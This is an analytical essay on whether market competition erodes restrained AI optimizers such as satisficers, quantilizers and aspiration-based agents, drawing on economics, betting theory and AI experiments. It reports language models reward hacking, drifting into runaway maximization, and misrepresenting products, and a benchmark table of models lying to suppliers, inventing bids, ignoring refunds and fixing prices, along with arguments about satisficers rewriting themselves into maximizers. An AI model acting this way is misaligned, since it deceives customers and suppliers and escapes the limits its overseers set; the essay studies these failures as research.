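Most commercial agents have to learn how their environment works. In 2023, an intern supervised by Heitzig tried to combine aspirations with Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns by trial and error to estimate the total future reward from each action. The results were promising on *bandit* problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with different average payouts, but much less promising in a simulated boat race and on an empty grid that the agent had to cross.

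Bandits are easier because each choice affects only the immediate payout. An agent that always aims for a payout halfway between those of the worst and best machines ends up with a total halfway between the worst and best totals. This rule fails when a payout depends on a sequence of choices. An agent that gets $100 only if it makes two good choices in a row, and makes each with a probability of one half, averages $25 rather than $50.

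Passing a target forward fixes that in theory, but it requires accurate estimates. A maximizer only has to rank its options correctly, so it still picks the best one if all its estimates are 30% too low. An agent with a target of 400 parts that underestimates every delivery by 30% ends up with 571.

Errors of this kind spoiled the experiments. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the agents took the highest-scoring actions and overshot the target. Later, to bring the average back down, they learned to avoid rewards near the end of each attempt. The method also had to learn three sets of estimates at once, for the agent's own behavior and for the upper and lower limits, and errors in one affected the others. A cruder rule, which just reduces the target by the amount the agent has already received, gave steadier results because it let the agent recover from overshooting. That rule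 can't guarantee that the agent will meet the target, since the remaining amount may be out of reach. Dima and colleagues later wrote that preliminary experiments with a single measure suggest that learning can work.

A different approach, the *decision transformer*, learns from recorded attempts, each labeled with the total reward it earned, and the user then specifies the total it should aim for. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, found that this request hardly affects the standard design's actions, because the network gives little weight to that part of its input. Their own design, which processes the requested total separately, came significantly closer to the target. They had commercial uses in mind, such as video games and educational software, where people do not always want the best-performing system.

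The problem persisted in later designs. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compared several of them on standard simulated tasks and consistently found a significant gap between the requested and the actual total. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the request made almost no difference. Some of the methods with the best peak performance aim for the maximum regardless of the total requested. Developers who compete on peak scores may therefore unintentionally lose the ability to hit a lower target.

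To remedy this, Yang and Zhang penalize the network during training whenever a higher request leads to an action that a second network rates as worse. This improved control considerably, and the system could also run at different requested speeds without training for that task. But they also prove, under some assumptions, that a sufficiently high request turns the system into a maximizer. Because the user sets the request, the system is easy to sell, but any customer under pressure from a competitor can remove the restraint by entering a high enough number.

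### Language models and capped rewards

Many companies would simply tell a language model what to aim for and when to stop. *BioBlue* (2025) tested language models in long-running simulations, including tasks where more of something is not always better, and found that they shifted toward maximizing a single measure without limit. The researchers' summary, *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, adds that the models usually did well at first, and sometimes until the end, but rarely recovered once they had gone wrong. A short trial before purchase could easily miss this. In *UltraHorizon* (2025), a set of long exploration tasks, some models submitted their results too early and others too late. Newer models may be better at stopping, but a well-chosen threshold would not prevent either failure.

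Capping the reward doesn't guarantee good behavior either. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small agents in a grid world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned a reward for finishing and a "satisfaction" reward for relieving three artificial needs, such as the need to see something new. One action reset all three needs at once.

Metoyer proved that satisfaction could never add more than 0.75 to an agent's total. In all 200 sampled layouts, some route to the goal earned more than that. The best strategy was to press the button once or twice and then finish the task. But the agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second environment, they learned it in none of the 20 runs with the button and all 20 without it.

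The agents did this because they failed to learn a strategy that would have earned them more reward, and most ended up acting almost at random. In one comparison, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone, but only one did when the satisfaction reward and its button were added. A penalty of 0.1 for each press solved the problem in every run, while a penalty of 0.01 left only 3 of 20 runs successful. The fix was a small change, but Metoyer could make it only because the button was a known flaw. These results come from small agents in toy environments, but they show that a limited goal can make a system less competitive simply because the goal is harder to learn.

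### When good enough keeps rising

A threshold can stay fixed when it is set by a physical need. A factory that uses 400 parts a week gains nothing from getting 500, however capable a rival's agent is. But buyers tend to judge savings, speed and quality against the best product they can get, so thresholds for these can rise as rivals improve.

Suppose switching products costs about $10,000, so the manufacturer and other buyers keep a restrained purchasing agent as long as its savings are within $10,000 of those from the best product on the market. A rival's product saves $85,000 in the first year, and its savings grow by 10% a year. The restrained agent considers the same 10,000 managers' plans as before: 9,499 negotiations, 500 supplier switches and one fraud. It picks at random among those that pass the buyers' threshold.

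| Years passed | Rival's savings | Least that buyers accept | Plans that pass | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $85,000 | $75,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | $93,500 | $83,500 | 501 | 0.2% |
| 5 | $136,900 | $126,900 | 501 | 0.2% |
| 6 | $150,600 | $140,600 | 1 | 100% |

At first, the threshold is fairly safe and puts the developer at little competitive disadvantage. A year later, negotiation saves as much as before but no longer meets the threshold, and after six years only the fraud does. The developer has to raise the threshold to keep its customers, but doing so removes the protection.

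The example is harsh because it assumes that the restrained agent's honest plans never improve. If the same technical progress raised the savings from negotiation by 10% a year, the gap between the products would start at $5,000 and take eight years to exceed $10,000. If buyers tolerated a gap of 10% instead of a fixed sum, they would never leave, because the gap would stay at about 6%. So a restrained system can keep its buyers as the threshold rises if it improves as quickly as its rivals and if buyers judge the gap as a percentage. Choosing a good threshold at the start does not protect a developer that falls behind in research.

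### Armstrong's objection

Even if the threshold never moved, it might not make the system safe. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the score is on average at least as high with a maximizer in charge. If a good plan is hard to work out and rewriting itself is easy, the rewrite is the satisficer's simplest way to meet the threshold.

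A commenter, BruceyB, described a game show in which an agent whose threshold is an average of 9 paperclips can reach it only by becoming a maximizer before the game starts. The game opens with a coin toss. If the agent loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it gets an offer of 9, and if it turns that down, it gets 10. A satisficer will take the 9 because 9 is enough, so its average before the toss is 8.5, which is below the threshold. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and average 9.

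Other commenters replied that the agent need not rewrite itself if it can choose a whole strategy in advance, since that strategy could include turning down the 9. Armstrong accepted the point but concluded that such an agent would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. That conclusion seems too strong. As another commenter noted, when several strategies reach the threshold, the agent can still choose among them in its original way. It has to maximize only when no other strategy reaches the threshold.

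Several people also objected, correctly, that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to become a maximizer, so the title of Armstrong's post is an exaggeration for easy tasks. But such a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming one either, and for a difficult task, becoming a maximizer may be the first workable plan it finds. The danger depends on how hard the threshold is to reach, so it grows when competition pushes the threshold up.

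Part of the disagreement was about definitions. One commenter proposed an agent that values an expected number of paperclips only if it is between 8 and 11. The agent would avoid becoming an ordinary maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot that range. Armstrong replied that this is just a maximizer with a different goal, and the two agreed that their remaining dispute was mostly about words.

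An aspiration with an upper limit resembles that proposal. Dima and colleagues note that even if the designer starts with "at least this much", their algorithm can turn the target into a range with a lower ceiling as the task goes on, and so avoid maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would. But a limit on the average still permits extreme plans if the agent carries them out only some of the time. The purchasing agent could meet its target of saving $80,000 on average by committing the $220,000 fraud about 36% of the time and doing nothing otherwise.

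Excluding such plans requires further rules. A designer who thinks of fraud in advance can make it one of the measures and cap its probability at, say, 0.1%. For dangers that nobody has listed, Dima and colleagues suggest choosing at random among adequate actions, staying close to what people normally do, and avoiding situations in which a malfunction could cause disorder in the surroundings. They call these criteria heuristic, and do not prove how much safety the criteria add or measure how much they reduce performance.

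### Caution only where it matters

A developer could also keep restraint cheap by using it rarely. Suppose that careful treatment makes an action 100 times as expensive, but only 0.1% of actions need it. Then 1,000 actions cost as much as 1,099 ordinary ones, or about 10% more. A rival that skips the careful treatment could charge about 9% less, a difference some customers would ignore. If 1% of actions need careful treatment, the total cost nearly doubles.

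This arithmetic includes only the expense of restraint. If restraint also makes the results worse, the loss depends on how much the dangerous actions are worth, and they may be the most valuable ones. Suppose the dangerous 0.1% of an agent's actions account for 30% of its value to the customer, and restraint halves their value. The customer then loses 15% of the agent's total value, on top of paying the higher price.

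The calculation also assumes that the developer knows which actions are dangerous. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the dangerous actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones. Safe actions are so much more common that about ten of every eleven alarms are false. The filter sends 1.1% of all actions for careful treatment, so the extra cost rises from 10% to 109%. To keep it below 20%, the false alarm rate has to be about 0.1%, and the filter still misses 1% of the dangerous actions.

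Some dangerous actions are easy to recognize. Most companies let only some employees move money out of the bank account and make the others submit a request. The manufacturer could restrict its purchasing agent in the same way, letting it reorder from approved suppliers on its own but not add a supplier or change the inspection rules. A company that arranges its work this way doesn't need a very sophisticated filter, because the risky actions have to go through a few known points.

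Other dangers come from a series of ordinary actions. Disputing an invoice is normal, and so is keeping a delivery while somebody checks who ordered it. Doing such things repeatedly in bad faith is fraud, but a filter that checks one action at a time may not flag any of them.

Testing may also put a task in the wrong category. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of classic safety tests to text and gave them to current language models. The models exploited flaws in the observed reward without being trained to, and some of their apparently safe behavior came from misunderstanding the task. A developer who saw only that behavior might list the task as safe, and the next model might understand the task better and find the flaw.

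*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a design that needs no list of dangerous tasks. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent allows for a very large loss. Once it is used to high rewards, it no longer considers it worthwhile to try a new scheme that might lead to that loss. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold.

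They prove that the agent can do this while exploring under a mentor's guidance less and less often. Its total shortfall compared with its best mentor grows more slowly than time, so the average shortfall per step shrinks toward zero. They also prove that, for a broad class of events with simple descriptions, the agent's own optimizing never causes such an event before a mentor has. In this theory, the performance lost to caution fades only relative to the mentor, so a rival that outperforms every available mentor could still be far ahead.

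A 10% overhead can also grow. *Safety tax functions* proposes treating the cost of safety as varying with how capable a technology is. A more capable purchasing agent may negotiate contracts, design parts and write its own software, and more of its actions could cause serious harm. If the share of actions that need careful treatment rises from 0.1% to 5%, and each still costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary action, the whole system becomes about six times as expensive to run as it would be without that treatment.

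## Whether markets favor full optimizers

The argument that competition favors full optimizers depends on buyers noticing what they lose by using restrained systems, and on unrestrained systems taking over the market as a result. Economists have debated a version of this argument since 1950, and their work supports the narrower claim that competition favors whatever grows fastest by the measures that bring in money. A system that always chooses the option with the highest expected score may not grow fastest.

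### From natural selection to profit

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) treats the economy as a form of natural selection. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers intended. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the surviving traffic will be, although none of the travelers planned anything.

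A firm can survive without maximizing profit, as long as it makes some profit and does better than its actual competitors. Alchian wrote that the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf." A restrained AI system could therefore do well for years in a market where every rival is also restrained, but lose its place as soon as one rival starts to optimize harder.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms that happen to behave like profit maximizers prosper and expand, while others lose resources and survive only with outside funding. He concluded that economists may treat the surviving firms as if they maximized profit. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter in which Friedman's argument holds. In the model, prices are fixed, every firm can use the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their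 profits, so the most profitable firm grows fastest and eventually dominates.

Markets may not always favor profit maximizers when prices can change. In a 2002 model by Blume and Easley, only profit maximizers last if the market settles down, but it may never settle down. Which firm is more profitable depends on prices, and prices depend on which firms currently hold the capital, so an inefficient firm can sometimes drive out an efficient one.

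### Why a profit maximizer can go bankrupt

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Friedman's. In their model, a firm's earnings fluctuate randomly around an average. Its managers decide how much to pay the owners and how much to keep in reserve, and the firm fails when the reserve reaches zero. Profit here means the expected present value of all the firm's future payouts.

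Managers who maximize profit pay out nothing until the reserve reaches a certain level, then pay out everything above it. An extra dollar in reserve makes bankruptcy a little less likely, but beyond that level the owners would rather have the dollar. The reserve therefore never exceeds that level, and a run of losses eventually uses it up. Dutta and Radner prove that such a firm is certain to fail.

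Suppose a firm earns $100,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000, and its owners discount future payouts at 5% a year. In the simplest version of the model, the best policy is to keep a reserve of up to about $838,000 and pay out everything above that. If the firm starts with a full reserve, the payouts are worth $2 million today, and the firm lasts about 120 years on average.

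Now suppose a more cautious firm starts with the same reserve and pays out a flat $50,000 a year. Its chance of surviving forever is

1 − e<sup>−2(m − w)y/s</sup>,

where m is average yearly earnings, w is the yearly payout, y is the starting reserve and s is the variance of yearly earnings. That comes to 88%. The reserve tends to grow, so a run of losses that would have ruined the firm early on does less and less damage.

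This caution lowers the present value of investors' payouts to about $935,000. That is still more than the $838,000 they put in, so they would fund the firm if they had no better use for the money. The cautious firm would get nothing if profit-maximizing firms could use all the money available, but Dutta and Radner argue that the best firms usually can't. When firms differ enough in productivity, a firm that is more productive than the weakest one to get funding can offer investors the going return and use what is left over to be cautious. New firms keep arriving, the profit maximizers among them keep failing, and some of the cautious ones never fail. After a long time, practically all surviving firms are ones that did not maximize profit.

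The proof fails if everyone can copy the most productive firm instantly, since no investor would then settle for less than the maximum. AI developers copy one another's training methods quickly, as they did when reasoning teams dropped the KL penalty, but matching a rival's chips or staff takes longer. Dutta and Radner also leave out takeovers, through which shareholders could replace managers who keep too large a reserve. Their preliminary work suggested that competition for customers guarantees neither the success nor the failure of maximizers.

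120 years is far too long to wait for a reckless AI competitor to go bankrupt. The model's caution also applies to how a firm manages its cash rather than to what it sells, so a developer could keep a huge reserve and still sell an agent that commits fraud. A reserve helps a developer restrain its AI only indirectly, by letting the developer sell a less popular product for longer.

Other models let firms that do not maximize survive, for reasons that have little to do with caution. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power can gain from spite, which means giving up profit to hurt a rival more. If a price cut costs the firm $1 million and its rival $3 million, the firm moves ahead of its rival. A developer that sells its AI below cost to ruin a more careful competitor would be doing the same thing. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992)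 shows that players who choose the best response to what everyone did last period need not drive out players who inherit a strategy that is always inferior.

*Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) comes closest to modeling a market of satisficers. In its model, each firm has a profit target, which in the long run must be at least the average profit in the whole economy. A satisficing firm can survive, but its target has to rise with the average.

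### A coin that favors the bettor

A bettor has $25 and a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. A correct call wins an amount equal to the stake. Every dollar bet on heads gains 20 cents on average, so a bettor who wants the highest expected wealth stakes everything on heads at every toss. A single tail then loses everything, and the chance of surviving 20 tosses is 0.6<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.004%.

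| Share of wealth staked on each toss | Average wealth after 20 tosses | Median wealth after 20 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $37 | $34 |
| 20% | $55 | $37 |
| 40% | $117 | $24 |
| 100% | $958 | $0 |

The average in the last row comes entirely from the rare bettor who calls all 20 tosses correctly and ends up with $26 million. For a bettor who stakes a fraction f each time, long-run growth per toss is

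0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f).

If a coin wins 60% of the time and pays even money, a bettor who stakes a fixed fraction of their wealth on each toss does best in the long run by staking 20%. Their wealth then typically grows by about 2% per toss. A bettor who stakes 40% tends to lose money slightly, even though the coin is favorable. For even-money bets in general, the fraction that maximizes long-run growth is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning. This rule is called the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly of Bell Labs.

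Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, had 61 people play this game with real money. Most were students or young professionals in economics or finance. They knew the odds, had half an hour, and could win at most $250. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, betting a constant 10% to 20% of the balance on each toss would have reached that maximum 95% of the time, but only 21% of the players reached it. Another 28% lost practically everything, and 18 of the 61 bet their whole balance on a single toss at some point. So people don't necessarily find the strategy that grows their money fastest, even when they know the odds.

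Selection can also take a while to remove reckless bettors. Suppose a million people stake everything on every toss, each with a separate coin, and another million stake 20%. After 20 tosses, only about 37 of the reckless bettors are left, but they have around $960 million between them, while the million cautious bettors have $55 million. Someone who studied only the richest people at that point might conclude that staking everything works. By the 40th toss, there is only about a 0.1% chance that any reckless bettor is left. If AI companies take similar gambles, the market leaders may for some time be the ones that gambled most and got lucky.

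Bankruptcy removes these bettors because they lose their own money. But when a developer's agent defrauds suppliers or damages a power grid, other people may bear most of the loss. Competition then does much less to discourage the gamble, even if the harm is great.

### What the cautious bettor maximizes

The bettor who stakes 20% is also a maximizer, because that stake maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, or equivalently its rate of growth. Growth is also central to Blume and Easley's account. In a market where traders differ only in their rules for saving and investing, the rule with the highest expected growth in its share of total wealth takes over. A rule can be rational by its owner's standards and still disappear because its owner wanted something other than growth.

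Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, work out who survives in an idealized market where people can bet on every possible event and total wealth stays within fixed limits. Each trader has a survival index,

log β − (KL divergence between the true probabilities and the trader's beliefs),

where β measures patience, as the weight the trader gives to the next period compared with this one. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually ends up with nothing.

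Suppose two traders bet on the 60% coin. One knows the true odds and spends 5% of their wealth each period (β = 0.95). The other wrongly believes that heads comes up 70% of the time but spends only 2% (β = 0.98). Their indexes are about −0.051 and −0.043, so the second trader ends up with all the wealth. In this case, the second trader's higher saving rate outweighs the disadvantage of being wrong about the coin.

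The objection is correct, and it limits what the betting example can show about restraint. A rival can avoid ruin without a safety restraint by telling its maximizer to maximize the logarithm of wealth. The system will then stake 20% of its wealth while still looking for the best plan it can find.

A bettor can also be too cautious. After 300 tosses, the median bettor who stakes 20% has $10,504, while one who stakes 5% has about $346. With a 15% stake, money grows only slightly more slowly per toss than with 20%, but the median bettor still ends up with about a third less. A small shortfall from the optimum matters little once, but it compounds over a long competition. The best stake depends only on the odds, whereas a safety restraint depends on how much harm the designers want to avoid, so the two would match only by coincidence.

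### What buyers can see

AI systems compete for users, revenue and funding. Users' payments cover the cost of computing, and investors decide who can afford to train the next model. Both groups judge by what they can see, such as benchmark rankings, demonstrations and monthly invoice totals.

In the purchasing example, suppose the cheaper supplier's faulty parts cost the manufacturer $100,000 a year. An agent that switches to that supplier saves $140,000 on the invoices, but only $40,000 once the faulty parts are counted. The restrained agent saves $80,000 either way. That is $40,000 more than the other agent really saves, but a buyer who looks only at the invoices would think it was $60,000 less. The restrained agent will look better only if the buyer traces more than $60,000 of the damage back to the other agent, and the factory's staff may instead blame the supplier, the assembly line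 or bad luck.

What buyers can see determines which product takes over. Suppose each agent starts with half the market, and its sales multiply each year in proportion to the savings buyers see. After five years, the unrestrained agent has 94% of the market if buyers see only the invoices, but 3% if they see all the damage. Selection is equally strong in both cases, but it favors savings on the invoice in the first and savings after damage in the second.

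Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is more pessimistic in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that evolution tends to produce selfish behavior, and that competition may weaken safety measures so much that natural selection determines which AI designs spread. He calls a trait selfish if it extends an AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on that work, warns of a "survival of the most addictive" among products. It also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, because that reduces human control.

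Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development is more like domesticating animals. People choose which systems to keep, and even in a ruthless market they can select for obedience and against aggression. The more foresight guides the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepts that Darwinian selection reliably produces selfish creatures and works in computers too, so the disagreement is about whether AI development is Darwinian enough to produce selfish systems.

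The comparison with domestication is persuasive for traits that people can observe, because breeders can select for those. A farmer soon finds out which dogs bite, but a company may use a purchasing agent for years without learning that it would invent rival quotes if it got the chance. A system selected for appearing to behave well may also learn to hide its faults, as the loan model did.

### Performance, cost and date

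A restrained system can fall behind because it performs worse, costs more or arrives later. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, calls these performance, cost and date competition, and points out that most contests involve all three to different degrees. A restraint that does no harm in one contest can therefore make a system uncompetitive in another.

Kokotajlo illustrates this with three imagined futures, without suggesting that they are the most likely. In one, the first system to reach a certain level of ability improves so quickly that its owner gains control of the future. The outcome depends mostly on who gets there first. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it finishes 100 days after a rival, so a few months of extra safety work would be enough to lose. A less capable system could win if it reached the critical level first,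 but a restrained one would then have to improve itself explosively, which is the sort of plan its restraint is supposed to prevent.

In another scenario, billions of AI agents take over the economy across several decades, and no one is in charge. Performance and cost decide which designs spread, and arriving first hardly matters. In the last, powerful factions scheme against one another for almost a decade, and the most cunning wins. Performance matters most here, because each faction will pay almost anything for the best AI advisers.

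One proposal Kokotajlo considers is *impact regularization*, which means changing an AI so that it deliberately avoids large effects on the world. Kokotajlo expects it to be cheap to run and fairly quick to build. It would perform very badly in the struggle between factions, because advice to a world leader is useless if it isn't allowed to change anything important. It would perform well in the gradual takeover, presumably because most paid work doesn't require a large effect on the world. Kokotajlo calls these verdicts "hot takes", and they cover only one kind of restraint. A quantilizer that imitates experienced strategists might do better as an adviser, although it would miss any brilliant move that none of them would consider.

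The favorable conclusion also depends on the size of the shortfall. If a rival's share of the economy grows 1% a year faster than a restrained system's, the ratio of the rival's share to the restrained system's rises by about 35% over 30 years, which leaves plenty of room for both. At 10% a year, the ratio rises by a factor of 17. Kokotajlo notes that in slow contests, small differences in performance and cost have time to outweigh luck. In a struggle between two factions, a 1% shortfall could matter immediately if it decides a single crucial move, as it can whenever a small lead wins everything.

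The general worry is that at least one unaligned AI will gain an advantage by cutting ethical corners that an aligned one won't. Kokotajlo thinks this advantage may be small, in which case it matters only when competition on performance and cost is extremely intense. Moderate time pressure might even help, by ending the contest before tiny advantages could eliminate everything people value, while leaving developers enough time to make their systems safe.

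### Growth for its own sake

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a 2025 talk whether good values can survive long-run competition even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want. He separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is an arms race, in which both sides would prefer fewer weapons and so could gain by making and keeping an agreement. The second, harder problem is a rival whose values give it an advantage.

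One hopeful idea is the *strategy-stealing assumption*, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose one agent wants to make people happy and another wants to make paperclips. Both need resources to do this, so the agent that wants to make people happy can copy everything the other does and spend its resources differently only at the end. If this always works, having good values doesn't put an agent at a competitive disadvantage.

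Carlsmith's counterexample is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted the galaxy for something, even for paperclips, would not do the same. An agreement would not help either, because the locust-like agent does not regard the burning as a loss. The example of the two traders betting on the coin is a mild version of the same problem. If both had known the odds, the one who spent 2% a period would still have become about 22 times as rich as the one who spent 5%, relative to where they started, within 100 periods, regardless of what the extra spending bought.

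Carlsmith also lists more ordinary ways the assumption can fail. A rival may be willing to lie and steal, or may spend less time thinking about whether its plans are wrong. Both apply directly to restrained optimizers, because they can copy almost any strategy except acting without restraint.

An audience member suggested that competition could reward goodness instead of eroding it, because companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them. If the wealth passes to agents that care only about growth, markets will serve those agents just as efficiently.

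A stronger reply is that Carlsmith chooses which rival values to consider. Some possible values will almost always beat any given set, but real competition includes only the rivals that somebody builds or that training happens to produce. Carlsmith concedes that this is "a little cheat-sy" and a reason for hope. A faster-growing rival also can't take what others already hold if defending it is easier than attacking it. One commenter put the chance that defense is easier in space at about 80%, and so estimated that leaving locust-like agents alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence about wars that nobody has fought, and thinks the best futures would need firm limits on these agents, despite the danger of giving anyone the power to enforce those limits.

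The reply is strongest against the strangest rivals. It is much weaker against a rival that simply lies when lying is profitable, because developers have already built such systems, as the *Vending-Bench 2* results show.

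## How restraint has fared in AI products and contests

Some AI systems that lie when lying is profitable have already competed against systems that do not, so the argument from competition can be checked against results as well as models. Quantilizers and aspiration-based agents have no sales record, so the evidence comes from other limits, such as requiring a person's approval, refusing to lie to suppliers or driving timidly. Some of these resemble restrained optimization only loosely.

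### Advice and action

One old proposal for keeping AI safe is to let it give advice but not act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such a system a *tool AI* and compared it to Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. An *agent AI* works out the best action in the same way and then carries it out.

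The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents. Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If a person's checks take up a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast.

A company gains more by removing the person as its AI improves. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent takes nine minutes to prepare an order and a manager takes one minute to approve it. Dropping the approval would save only a tenth of the time. Once better software prepares the order in one second, approval takes up 98% of the total time, and a rival that needs no approval is 61 times as fast.

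Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside sources to consult will learn more from the same resources. There is also a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always limit itself to giving advice. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also assumes a score that reflects what people want. By the same logic, a maximizer never does worse than a restrained optimizer, since it could always pick the restrained system's plan, but this is only guaranteed on the proxy score it maximizes.

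Events have mostly gone the way Gwern expected. Fortune (2026) describes shops and cafés where AI agents hire staff, manage supply chains and pass labor inspections without a human decision-maker. Andon Labs, which started with a vending machine, set them up. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that, a year on, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" at running the machine. Petersson is not a neutral judge, because Andon Labs has a platform for autonomous companies.

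In an essay, Gwern expected regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together to slow the spread of AI agents. One of the essay's examples is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. High-frequency traders can't have many people checking their software's decisions, so when something goes wrong, losses can mount before anyone steps in.

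This is good evidence that buyers notice some kinds of restraint, such as delays, and pay to avoid them. But a tool AI still optimizes fully. In Karnofsky's description, it calculates which action would maximize its score and then explains that action to a person. A tool version of the purchasing agent would recommend the $220,000 fraud if asked for the largest saving. A quantilizer with access to the company's bank account would probably never commit the fraud, even though it acts without asking anyone. The spread of agents could even increase demand for restraint like the quantilizer's, because a company that no longer checks each order depends more on its agent to avoid extreme plans.

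### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models to win customers, votes or attention. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 training examples and another 1,024 for testing.

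For each example, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who read both versions, gave their thoughts and picked one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the version most of the audience preferred. In the other, called *text feedback*, it also learned to predict the audience's thoughts on each version. El and Zou then matched each trained model against its untrained original and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content.

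These are the results for text feedback. An even contest would give the trained model 50% of the choices.

| Task and model | Trained model preferred | Harm checked | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
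| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though there was no silicone in the product description. In a post about a bombing, another raised the death toll from "at least 78" to 80. The models had been explicitly instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior became more common.

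The abstract pairs a 6.3% sales gain with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different versions of Llama, which makes the tradeoff in the sales task look worse than it was. The version that gained 6.3 percentage points in sales misrepresented products 5.7% more often than before. The version with the 14% rise gained 5.9 points and misrepresented products in 2.6% of pitches, up from 2.3%.

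An increase that small can't explain most of the gain. If a developer threw out every pitch that GPT-4o flagged and lost all of those contests, Llama would still win at least 53.3% of the time and keep more than half of its lead. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive for almost no gain, while Llama's posts became more popular and spread less disinformation. Deception often accompanied success in these experiments, but it doesn't seem to have been the main cause. A developer that could reliably detect false claims could forbid them without losing much.

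The simpler training method also comes close to a restraint described earlier, since keeping the better of two messages is best-of-N with N = 2. Exact selection can at most double how often a model produces any kind of message, yet with this method Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from 1.7% to 4.0% of posts, a factor of about 2.4. The excess over a doubling may be chance, since the percentages amount to roughly 17 and 41 posts out of 1,024. It may also have occurred because a trained model only approximates the selection it learned from.

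El and Zou had real people compare sales pitches from one trained Llama model with those from the original. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, close to the simulated result. This supports the idea that buyers respond to optimization, although nobody in the study spent money or received a product, so they couldn't discover false claims, such as a case described as silicone that wasn't. Customers who return goods and write angry reviews might reduce the advantage, while voters have to wait until the next election to respond. El and Zou point out that the public usually bears the harm, and that companies pay only if a court finds them liable.

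### Honest and dishonest vending machines

A model that refuses to lie in Vending-Bench 2 still looks for the most profitable plan among those it hasn't ruled out. It therefore resembles a maximizer with fewer options, rather than a system that stops once its profit reaches a threshold.

The table gives average results for models running a business alone. Most of the figures and descriptions of the models' conduct come from Andon Labs. It counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true price in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds details about Opus 5.

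| Model | Final balance | Conduct alone or against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, ignored refunds, fixed prices |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied about refunds, fixed prices |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
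| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

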